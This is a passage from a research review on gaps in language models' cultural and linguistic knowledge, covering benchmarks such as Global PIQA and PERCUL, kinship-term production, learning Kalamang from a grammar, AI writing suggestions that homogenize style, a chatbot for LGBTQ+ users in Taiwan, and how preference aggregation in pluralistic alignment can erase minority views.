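Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, is the clearest case of missing knowledge. The best model understood it well enough to answer nearly all the translated questions, yet it seems to have known fewer than half of the answers to the native questions, which Lingala speakers wrote about everyday life. Weak language skill can't explain much of that difference. The result for Isoko, from Nigeria, is harder to interpret, because scores were higher on the native questions than on the translated ones. The translated questions may have been awkward, or the native ones easy. *Global PIQA* warns that the native questions vary considerably in difficulty from language to language.

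Each language has only 100 questions, so chance can also affect the scores. The best score for Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, could easily have come from guessing. Most of the question writers were researchers, whose idea of everyday life may differ from that of other speakers.

Models score much higher in widely spoken languages on benchmarks drawn from local exams. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, which collects regional questions from many countries, according to figures a reader listed in a Hacker News discussion of the model's system card. Leading models therefore know most of what Indian exams are likely to cover about India. But exams test what textbooks contain, whereas *Global PIQA* is meant to cover things that everybody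 in a community knows and few people write down.

### Separating language skill from knowledge

Comparing raw scores in two languages can hide what a model knows. A model might learn a lot about Nepal from Nepali text but read Nepali so badly that it still scores higher in English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate knowledge from reading ability across about 80 models and 13 languages.

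The researchers used two kinds of multiple-choice questions. The general ones came from Global-MMLU and required no knowledge of any particular culture. The culture-specific ones came mostly from regional benchmarks such as MILU and INCLUDE. They asked every question both in the local language and in English. They also named the country with every culture-specific question, so a model couldn't go wrong just by assuming the user was American.

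Because one set of questions might be harder than the other, they did not compare percentages directly. They estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, using a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one point higher has a 73% chance. Each model gets a separate ability for each language and kind of question. The researchers then calculated three gaps:

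global gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

local gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-specific questions

knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

The global gap measures how much worse a model handles the language itself. Subtracting it from the local gap should leave any advantage the local language has in reaching local knowledge. The table groups the languages by how much digital text and data they have, from least to most. Some differences are slightly inexact because of rounding.

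| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the subtraction is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model gets 70% of questions right in English, a global gap of −1.22 would lower its score to about 41% on general questions in Telugu or Nepali. A local gap of −0.27 would lower it only to about 64% on culture-specific questions in those languages.

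The knowledge gap favored the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when models do worse in a local language, the cause is often weak language skill rather than missing knowledge. If so, training that improves a model's Telugu should bring out knowledge it already has.

Results from five models, each adapted to a particular language, partly support this. All five did better on culture-specific questions in that language than in English, which general models usually did not. But the knowledge gap was larger than in general models only for the three adapted to Greek or Polish. It was slightly smaller for the two adapted to Persian and Arabic, so their training seems mainly to have improved their command of the language.

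### What the knowledge gap leaves out

The knowledge gap compares a model's results under two ways of asking, so it can be large even when the model has very little knowledge. Suppose a model gets 40% of culture-specific questions right in both Telugu and English. Its local gap is zero, so if its global gap is −1.22, its knowledge gap is +1.22. That is well above the average for Telugu and Nepali, even though the model gets most of the questions wrong in both Telugu and English.

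Guessing could also produce a positive gap. Suppose that in English a model knows 60% of the answers to general questions and 20% of the answers to culture-specific ones, and guesses the rest from four options. It would score 70% and 40%. If it knew a third fewer answers of each kind in the local language, its scores would fall to 55% and 35%. The researchers' formula would then give a global gap of −0.65 and a local gap of −0.21, and so a knowledge gap of about 0.43, even though the local language gave no special access to local knowledge. This happens because guessing shrinks differences between low scores more than differences between high ones, and the method doesn't correct for it.

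However, some models did better in the local language without any correction, and guessing can't turn a disadvantage into an advantage. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had positive local gaps for most languages, and most models had them for Chinese and French. These results are more convincing than the 98% figure because they don't depend on subtracting one gap from another.

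They do depend on translation, though. Zhang and colleagues assume that a question is equally hard in both languages. Translators put the general questions from English into the local language, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific ones from the local language into English. If translation makes a question even slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on general questions and English scores on culture-specific ones. Both effects increase the knowledge gap.

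The researchers had native speakers rate the English translations and kept only the good ones. The raters found serious errors in 7% of the Nepali questions and none of the Telugu ones. But a correct translation can still leave out something that helps a reader find the answer.

The choice of models and languages also limits the result. The researchers excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, because the gaps mean little for a model that can barely read the language. That is sensible, but it removes the models most likely to lack the knowledge. Telugu has more than 80 million speakers and Nepali is a national language, so neither is among the worst-served languages. For a language like Burushaski or Nuer, a low score may well mean that the model lacks both the language and the knowledge. There were also only 129 culture-specific questions in Telugu, 75 in Polish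 and 73 in Japanese.

### Bread, sugar bowls and burning seeds

*PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a 592-question test of Persian culture, gives some idea of what a translation can lose. Native Persian speakers chose several hundred aspects of Iranian life, such as dishes, clothes, gestures and institutions, and wrote notes on them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the notes into short stories that hint at the subject without naming it, and the speakers corrected the stories.

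In one story, a girl tells her mother that she came first in an exam. The mother fetches a small container, and smoke and a pleasant smell fill the room. She circles her daughter while silently reciting a prayer. The right answer is that she burned *espand*, the seeds of wild rue, which many Iranians burn to ward off the evil eye. One of the wrong answers is that she lit an incense stick.

Ordinary Iranians got 93% of the questions right. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 81.7%, though it may have had an advantage because it helped write the stories. These models date from 2024, so the gap is probably smaller now.

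The researchers then translated the stories into English. If the models had mainly been struggling with Persian, their scores should have risen. Instead, the scores of the strongest models fell by 6.6% to 14.5%. The researchers looked at the questions that Claude had answered correctly in Persian but not in English, and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

- In about 19%, the translation was correct but lost some of the cultural meaning. Iranians treat bread with a respect that English readers wouldn't infer from the word "bread".
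- In about 27%, English had no equivalent and the translation was wrong or too vague. Persian has different names for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and *nabat*, a crystallized sugar, but the English version called them all a "sugar bowl".
- In the remaining 54%, the translation was accurate and the model still got the answer wrong.

The first two groups are evidence that translation can change a question's difficulty. The last group fits Zhang and colleagues' idea that models can reach some knowledge more easily in the language they learned it in. Some of the answers in that group may have changed by chance, since models often change an answer when a question is reworded. But if they had all changed by chance, about as many answers should have changed from wrong to right, and the researchers found fewer.

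Some of the answers improved because the translator had turned *tombak* into "*tombak* (a type of Persian drum)", which helped the model identify what the story was about. In *Translating the Untranslatable*, bilingual readers ranked several English versions of Spanish and Japanese sentences, and on average they preferred the ones that added an explanation. A careful translation may therefore make a test easier by giving away part of the answer, and a literal one may make it harder.

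When the models answered wrongly in Persian, they most often chose an option that was partly right. For example, one story described drums and dancing in a seaside village. The correct answer was Bandari music, a style from Iran's southern coast, and the wrong options included "traditional coastal dance". A model that chooses this option has understood the scene only in general terms. We can't tell from the test whether it had never learned about Bandari music or had only failed to connect it with the clues.

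A low score may reveal little about what a model knows. PersianMind, a model adapted to Persian, had one of the lowest scores, answering 3.3% of the questions correctly, which is far below chance. It had mostly replied that the answer was not among the options. Zhang and colleagues also tested PersianMind, on different questions, and it must have scored above 35%, since they would have excluded it otherwise. For open models, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options instead of asking for a written reply, so PersianMind could not reject all the options.

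### Choosing a kinship term and writing one

All these tests let the model choose from a list, so they test recognition, not production. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, compared choosing a term with writing one. They had five open models each write 462 short birthday greetings or wedding invitations to relatives, in Hindi, Tamil or Korean. The English instructions stated the exact relationship, such as "father's elder brother", so a correct Hindi message should address him as *tau*. They also gave two of the models four-option multiple-choice questions about the same relationships.

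GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose the right term for 90.67% of the relationships but used it in only 36.00% of its messages about them. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the right term 77.92% of the time and wrote it 24.24% of the time. The table shows all five models' writing scores. The last column is the score for relatives on the father's side minus the score for those on the mother's side, for five pairs of relatives in Hindi, such as the father's mother and the mother's mother. For nieces and nephews, it is the score for a brother's children minus the score for a sister's.

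| Model | Messages with the right term | Hindi: father's side minus mother's side |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.29% | +3.3 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.70% | +13.3 points |
| Sarvam-M | 40.48% | +43.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.06% | +90.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.24% | +66.7 points |

In Hindi, the models scored an average of 43.3 points higher for relatives on the father's side than on the mother's, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 90 points higher. When it had to greet a maternal grandmother, it wrote *dadiji*, which means a father's mother. One concept seems to have displaced another, perhaps because Hindi writing mentions the father's family more often, but the researchers couldn't see the models' training data and don't offer a cause. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 had almost no such bias, so current models can avoid it.

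The bias was much weaker in the other languages. In Korean, the father's side led by an average of 4 points. In Tamil it led by 9 points, even though the researchers' list gives the same Tamil word for both relatives in four of the five pairs, so differences of that size probably mean little.

The gap between choosing and writing is too large to dismiss, but the two tasks were not equally fair. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions came from the general list of kinship terms and were often easy to rule out. In the question about a father's younger brother, for example, they included the words for a nephew and a mother's sister. A model could reject both while knowing only roughly what the terms mean. If every question had offered *tau*, *chacha* and the word for a mother's brother together, the multiple-choice scores might have been much lower.

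The scores for writing have the opposite problem. A program marked a message correct if it contained an accepted spelling and wrong otherwise. It could reject a message that used a valid regional word or an inflected form, and accept one that addressed the uncle wrongly but mentioned the right term in an explanation. Nearly a third of the messages that passed also contained another kinship term. The researchers did not have people check a sample, so the program's error rate is unknown.

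The list of correct answers may also contain mistakes, although two native speakers of each language approved it. For Tamil, it gives *marumagal* for both a brother's daughter and a sister's daughter. In the traditional Tamil system, a man uses that word for his sister's daughter but calls his brother's daughter *magal*, "daughter", as he would his own. A model that followed this system could have a correct answer marked wrong.

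Llama's Korean results show how much the marking can matter. Llama chose the right Korean term every time but failed whenever it had to write one. All 162 of its Korean messages used Korean written in Latin letters, mixed with English explanations, and none contained Korean script. These failures don't show whether Llama can distinguish between the Korean terms for different uncles.

This can't explain GPT-OSS-120B's failures, because it always wrote in the right script. In over half of the failed messages across the five models, the program found some other kinship term. The models therefore often seem to have used a term for the wrong relative, even though the instructions specified the relative exactly. The most likely explanation, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, is that it has learned roughly what the terms mean but can't reliably recall the less common ones. Whether it has the concept of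 a maternal grandmother depends on the test, since it passes the recognition test but mostly fails the production test.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

If a model does lack knowledge, a user may be able to supply it. Pardasani and Singh gave a small model access to a table of kinship terms, and it correctly produced two terms that it had got wrong before. Other researchers have tried to supply a model with knowledge of an entire language.

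Kalamang is an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers. *Cartridges* (2025) describes it as having virtually no presence on the web, so models can have learned almost nothing about it in training. In the original Kalamang experiment, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and asked them to translate new sentences. These materials improved the models' scores a good deal, which suggested that a model could learn a language by reading a description of it.

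In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book had helped. They separated its translated examples from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the model's translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a correct translation.

| What the model received | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
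|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Translated examples only | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book did better for translation into Kalamang, but most of that lead disappeared when the researchers gave the model the example sentences with a word-by-word breakdown, which scored 33.7. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, two languages the model had already seen. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use the explanations effectively for translation.

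The explanations alone were much better than nothing, and a long list of grammatical features from a linguistic database helped the model tell correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. The author had also written the book for linguists, not learners. But the model learned to translate mainly from seeing the language in use. Similarly, when Chance and Chang gave models definitions of reclaimed slurs, the definitions changed the models' reasons more than their decisions. Showing a model several people using a community's concept may therefore help it use the concept correctly more than a definition would.

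Results from a 2024 model may understate what current models can do. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) treats learning from a grammar as a skill that developers can train. In its experiments, researchers gave a model linguistic material about a language and rewarded it for good translations. The model improved at translating languages that were not in the training. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample translations mostly helped with the languages in the samples.

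One weakness of these experiments is that nobody can be sure how much a model already knew about a rare language. *Rashid* (2026) avoids this by using ciphers to create languages that no model can have seen, while keeping the good tests and tools that exist for widely used languages. But a cipher changes only the words. Enciphered English still uses the same word for all kinds of uncle, so a model that learns the cipher has learned new labels for concepts it already had. To find out whether a prompt can also supply a missing concept, researchers would need speakers of a language like Kalamang to explain something English has no word for and then judge how the model uses it.

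## Whether models narrow or widen the concepts people use

A model contributes to hermeneutical injustice only by affecting what people think, say or hear, so a gap in its concepts is not an injustice by itself. People who write with a model may start describing their lives in its terms, and Mollema fears that communities will lose concepts this way. But a model may also give someone a word for an experience that nobody around them can name.

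Most research on this question measures text, which is easier to collect than evidence of how people understand themselves. But someone can send an email in a borrowed style without thinking any differently.

### Writing with suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with help from GPT-4o. Whenever these participants paused, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared in gray, which they could accept or ignore. The model was given the topic but not the writer's country. Its first suggestion for a food was always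 pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was Christmas.

The Indian participants took 53% of their text from the suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans. The researchers measured how similar the two groups' writing was using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Most of the movement was toward American writing. Indians who had suggestions moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans who had none, while Americans who had suggestions moved 0.12 closer to Indians who had none.

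The leave emails changed more than you would expect from these small numbers. A simple program trained to tell which country a writer came from correctly classified 83% of the emails written without suggestions but only 60% of those written with them. Always answering "India" would have been right 55% of the time.

The suggestions had little effect on what people chose to write about. Sushi appeared in three of the texts that Indian participants wrote with suggestions and in none of those written without, and the share who chose Christmas barely changed. The suggestions had more effect on how people described their subjects. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations", which could describe a festival almost anywhere.

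The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent evidence although only 118 people wrote the texts. The experiment also measured only the texts, not whether the participants thought about Diwali differently afterwards.

### Apologizing to the boss

Models can also pass on habits that aren't American. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they could edit a draft written by a model. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite indirectness. The researchers counted expressions of politeness and indirectness per 100 words.

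Without help, the Japanese participants used more of these expressions than the Americans. Their emails contained 3.70 fewer per 100 words with the direct draft and 0.23 more with the indirect one. The Americans' emails contained 4.90 more with the indirect draft and 0.53 fewer with the direct one. Both groups therefore changed their writing most when the draft differed from their usual style.

This mostly shows that people change little in the drafts they are given. On average, at least 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft unlike the writer's own style was bound to cause a large shift. The researchers had also chosen the drafts to contrast as strongly as possible. All three models they used to prepare the drafts wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English. A Japanese employee who prompts a model in Japanese may therefore get a draft closer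 to local custom than the direct one in the experiment.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But they chose how much to use the model, and people with weaker opinions may be more willing to let a model write for them.

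The researchers avoided that problem by giving three models essays that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback. The models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions had, and they all shifted it in much the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes altered an argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could use the cars efficiently.

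Some evidence suggests that models affect people's views and speech as well as their writing. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model moved people's own views toward those the model expressed. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues suggesting that people have begun to use models' typical expressions in speech. Both findings make it harder to dismiss the changes in writing as superficial, though neither shows that anyone has lost a concept.

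### How alike models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves when they answer open-ended requests, and that different models give similar answers. If models differed enough, they might influence their users in different ways, and writing as a whole might stay varied.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* In its main example, the original paper reported that models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters. Several analyses contradicted this, including one that sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since two lentil soup recipes resemble each other more than either resembles a love poem, whoever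 wrote them. Some similarity remained after a stricter comparison, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tries to meet this objection by also measuring how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary. It tested 18 models and calculated:

normalized similarity = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within a model)

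The random distance is the average distance between answers picked at random from all the prompts and models. For meaning, it was 0.895. Answers to the same prompt were 0.176 apart when they came from two models and 0.101 apart when they came from one. The score is therefore 0.905, where 1 would mean that switching models changed the answer no more than asking the same model again.

But the score is high largely because the random distance is so large, which means it again depends on the comparison with unrelated prompts. If we compare the other two figures directly, answers from different models are about 1.7 times as far apart as answers from one model. It would therefore be an exaggeration to call the models "nearly identical", though they are alike.

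These figures also don't show whether models are more alike than people are. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) offers better evidence. It found that models largely agree about which parts of a text matter most, but agree only weakly with human readers. Someone who asked three models to summarize women's testimony about their jobs might get much the same selection from each, without the details readers would have noticed.

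Developers and users can reduce the sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) made four open models reason in another language before answering in English, by starting the model's reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". In 15 attempts at a question, Qwen3-8B gave about four distinct answers when it reasoned in English, an average of over five when it reasoned in other languages, and about six when it reasoned in Hebrew. An AI judge found almost no loss of quality.

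All these studies measure only text, and more varied text doesn't necessarily express more points of view. For example, six different answers about disability could all be written from an outsider's point of view.

### Losing the misunderstandings

Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that people need some of the misunderstandings that models smooth over. She takes the term *epistemic friction* from José Medina, who uses it for the productive tension between conflicting points of view. People whose lives don't fit the usual concepts are well placed to notice problems with those concepts. When they try to explain themselves and fail, they and their listeners have a reason to stop and work out what is missing.

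Ramsoomair thinks models remove these occasions. Where a person might say "I don't know" or ask a question, a model tends to give a confident answer based on the most common interpretation. When it edits a message, it may replace an unusual phrase with a familiar one that means something else, and the reader can't tell that anything was lost. She imagines people exchanging emails by clicking on suggested replies and never finding out that they disagree.

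The history of the term "sexual harassment" gives her argument some support. Lin Farley's students saw what they had in common only because they compared their experiences in class. If each had privately asked a chatbot to help with a resignation letter, they might all have got good letters without learning that the others had similar experiences.

Ramsoomair considers the objection that a model's mistakes can be productive because they expose blind spots. She describes how Facebook's translation system turned a Palestinian's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. An error like that can prompt developers to improve their Arabic data. She replies that the system itself doesn't investigate its mistakes and only produces more text. But people can, as they did in this case. Her argument is stronger for mistakes that nobody notices, such as a fluent summary that leaves out the speaker's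 main point.

She offers no data of her own. The increase in neutral essays that Abdulhai and colleagues found is what one would expect if she is right, since an essay that takes no side gives readers little to disagree with. She recommends teaching people to question model output, and cites work in which Black students learned to identify racial bias in tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly.

### Models that change concepts

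Ramsoomair worries that models keep inadequate concepts in place. In a conference talk, the Cambridge researcher Lena Wang (2026) argued that models can also replace the concepts people have. Wang's argument is about predictive models, which have to sort people into categories to predict something about them. Because of the trade-offs developers make in building a model, its categories differ from the human ones. If institutions adopt the model's category, it can replace the old one. Wang calls such models "conceptual engineers" and thinks they can change who people are by changing how people think of themselves.

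Kay and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with an example from the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi. Some health services use software to score patients' risk of misusing opioids. Pozzi argues that the software in effect determines what "addiction" means for a patient's diagnosis, even though no person chose that meaning. A patient in pain may then have to dispute this unwritten definition.

The argument applies less clearly to chatbots. A risk score has authority because doctors act on it, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's description of autism. But a chatbot gives its description to far more people, some of whom will use it to decide whether they are autistic. Concepts can also change for the better, as when the activists at Cornell changed how people thought about work. The problem in Pozzi's example seems to be that the patients had no say.

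### Models as a source of concepts

Kay and colleagues describe several ways in which models wrong people, but they also think models could add to a community's hermeneutical resources. A chatbot could offer someone several interpretations of an experience, find similar stories from history, or share other users' experiences with their consent. It could also simulate an experience for people who haven't had it. They suggest that models may be less bound by human habits of interpretation because they differ so much from us, though post-training pushes them back toward a "neutral" voice that is really the dominant one.

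They haven't tested the proposal, and they accept that a chatbot can't replace the gatherings in which marginalized groups develop their ideas. They see it mainly as a way to help people who are cut off from their communities. Simulation is the riskiest part of the proposal because models often write about disabled and queer people as outsiders would. Finding real people's stories avoids some of that risk.

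Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, built something similar with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, where same-sex marriage has been legal since 2019 but many people still disapprove of it. They first interviewed ten people about social media. One woman had noticed feelings for other girls in elementary school but had no word for them until she found anonymous chat apps for lesbians. An asexual student said that supportive comments hardly existed outside their own circle, and that explaining asexuality to strangers online was exhausting, like giving free lessons to people who don't care. The friction Ramsoomair values can be unpaid work for the person who has to explain.

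The words these people needed already existed but were hard to find when they needed them. After design workshops with eight people, the researchers built a chatbot called Queerbot. Participants contributed books, films, websites and their own experiences, and the researchers added articles and gender theory. Before answering, the chatbot looked up relevant passages in these sources and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users could paste in a hostile post and ask for support, an explanation of the issues, or several possible replies.

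Eleven other people tried Queerbot in sessions of about an hour and a half. When one described an unpleasant encounter without using the word "misogyny", Queerbot supplied it, and the participant said this gave them an issue to explore and a way to reflect on their own position. Another was reassured to learn that someone had already taken the path they hoped to take. Several liked having arguments and sources ready for debates on unfamiliar subjects. But one found Queerbot's comfort "a little hollow compared to real people".

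Unlike most research on narrowing, this study asked people about their understanding of themselves, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot improved that understanding. The participants were between 19 and 31, and many were recruited through community networks. After a single session, they reported their impressions to the people who had built the chatbot. Nobody used an ordinary chatbot or a search engine for comparison. Gemini might have suggested "misogyny" without the collection.

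### Finding a word and making one

Chen and colleagues distinguish between forming a shared concept, gaining access to it and applying it. Queerbot was built to help people gain access to concepts and apply them. Communities and scholars had already formed those concepts, so the chatbot could help in what Fricker calls the midway cases, where a community has a concept that others lack. The study doesn't show that a chatbot could have helped Carmita Wood before anyone had coined "sexual harassment".

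A model could probably help make a new concept by suggesting names, as the activists did for each other. But a name that one user and a chatbot agree on won't help at a benefits office until other people recognize their own experience in it and officials then accept it. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people did much of this work together. Members of an online forum for bisexual people developed their own terms, jokes and memes, which helped both newcomers and established members understand themselves.

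The findings on narrowing and widening are compatible, because the people in these studies used models in different ways. In the writing experiments, people kept much of the text that models gave them. In the Taiwan study, people asked about their own problems, and the answers drew on material their community had chosen. The evidence for narrowing is stronger, since it comes from larger experiments with comparison groups, but it is mostly about what people write. There is much less evidence for widening, though it is about the people themselves. A better test would give one group an ordinary chatbot, another a chatbot like Queerbot and a third no chatbot for several months, then have everyone explain an experience to a stranger without help.

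Finding a word can also narrow how people see themselves. Participants in Taiwan often felt that labels were inadequate, though one said they still needed some "to live in today's society". The participants preferred the longer descriptions Queerbot wrote about them, which they could correct or delete. Chen and colleagues warn that the chatbot may favor common experiences over rarer ones, and that it could invent theories or sources in a reassuring tone. One participant pointed out that people still questioning their identity can't be expected to check what it tells them. The women at Cornell rejected several terms before settling on one, but someone who gets a plausible label from a chatbot in a few seconds may stop looking before finding out it doesn't fit.

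## What the gaps mean for pluralistic alignment

Queerbot drew on material that members of one community had chosen. A general-purpose chatbot has to serve people from thousands of communities, and developers usually train it on the pooled judgments of many raters. When raters disagree, pooling favors the majority's preference. Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* want models to serve people with differing values and perspectives rather than one average user.

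Most research on pluralistic alignment concerns disagreement between views that researchers already know about. But a model can't reflect a community's view if it lacks the concepts the view depends on, doesn't use them, or has only an outsider's version of them.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model could be pluralistic. One is *Overton pluralism*, which means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question that has no single correct one. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable.

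This form of pluralism requires a model to bring up each view unprompted, so the model must pass the production test for the concepts in those views. The definition of "reasonable" can also exclude small communities. The Akan are a large share of Ghana's population but a tiny share of the world's, so whether a good answer about fatherhood must mention *ntoro* depends on which population the researcher considers.

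*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of political thought. It can bring out concepts that a model has but doesn't use by default. However, the user has to know which perspective to ask for. A distorted concept is also easy to miss, because the answer does change when the user asks. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, therefore propose checking whether the change goes in the right direction:

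improvement = distance of the default answers from the group's own answers − distance of the steered answers from the group's own answers

GPT-5 would have scored close to zero on this measure for Japan, since its answers barely moved toward Japanese ones.

*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. Sorensen and colleagues see it as most useful for simulating populations or trying out survey questions. It presupposes that researchers know what the possible answers are, usually because a survey has listed them. Even then, a good score can hide an omission. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time:

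distance = ½ × (0 + 10 + 10) = 10 percentage points

The distance is small, but an answer that one person in ten would give has disappeared.

A model whose answers matched a country's population exactly would still rarely express the views of its small communities. Taiwan has about 23 million people, about 5,000 of them Tao, so a model that matched Taiwan would give a distinctively Tao answer about once in 4,600 tries. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that it is unclear which population a model should match, and that copying a population's opinions may reproduce its inequalities.

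### An obligation that neither answer mentions

Suppose a user writes, "My mother can't live alone anymore. What should my brothers and I do?" A model produces two answers, and a company asks 1,000 raters from many countries to choose the better one. Answer A recommends comparing care homes. Answer B recommends that whichever child has the most room take her in. Suppose also that in one community, the youngest child inherits the family house and in return owes the parents care for life, an obligation the community has a word for. Its members would first ask which child is the youngest, but neither answer mentions birth order.

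A common way to learn from such choices is to give each answer a score, so that:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 600 raters choose A and 400 choose B, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. The company then notices that it has no raters from the community and hires 200 of its members. They all choose B, because it at least keeps the mother in the family. Each answer now has 600 votes, so the difference in scores falls to zero. The model will recommend B more often, and the data will record the community as favoring B, although its members think B may give the duty to the wrong person.

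Hiring 2,000 more raters from the community would only raise B's score further. Analyzing their choices separately wouldn't help either, because the company would learn only that this community strongly prefers B to A. The program that learns the scores could score an answer that named the obligation, but that score would be a guess based on what the answer had in common with A and B. The model would also have to write such an answer during training before a high score could make similar answers more likely.

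Combining several models doesn't solve the problem. A developer could build one model for each community and mix their answers:

final probability of an answer = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

Each P is the probability that one model gives the answer, and each w is that model's weight. If every P is zero, the result is zero whatever the weights. Real models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, but an answer that appears once in a billion tries is too rare to be useful.

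*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit: whichever they choose, their choice doesn't show that they want a mamey.

A comment box would let a rater write, "You should have asked who is the youngest." As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, choosing between two answers doesn't record people's reasons, how strongly they feel, or any preference that the answers didn't bring up. Comments can record all of these, but they affect the model only if developers use them in training. Raters also have to think to mention the obligation, and people often don't mention what they take for granted.

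Members of the community could instead write their own answer, C. Raters could then compare it with A and B, and the developer could train the model to imitate it. C would add something that no number of votes between A and B could. But it would probably lose a worldwide vote, because most raters have never heard of the obligation. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) warns that majority votes and averages can erase minority views in this way. The developer would have to keep C as a good answer for some users even if most raters preferred another.

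The same thing can happen with simple facts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) gives a Malaysian example in which "1957" and "1963" are both acceptable answers, depending on how one reads the question. Malaya became independent in 1957 and became part of the new state of Malaysia in 1963. A method that picks a single winner rewards "1957" and treats "1963" as a mistake.

### What the preference datasets record

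Two large public datasets were designed to include a wider range of raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 models. Each participant wrote an opening message, often about their values or a controversial subject, and rated up to four models' answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Meta's Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) has far more comparisons but covers only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

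| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Who wrote the answers | Models | Models |
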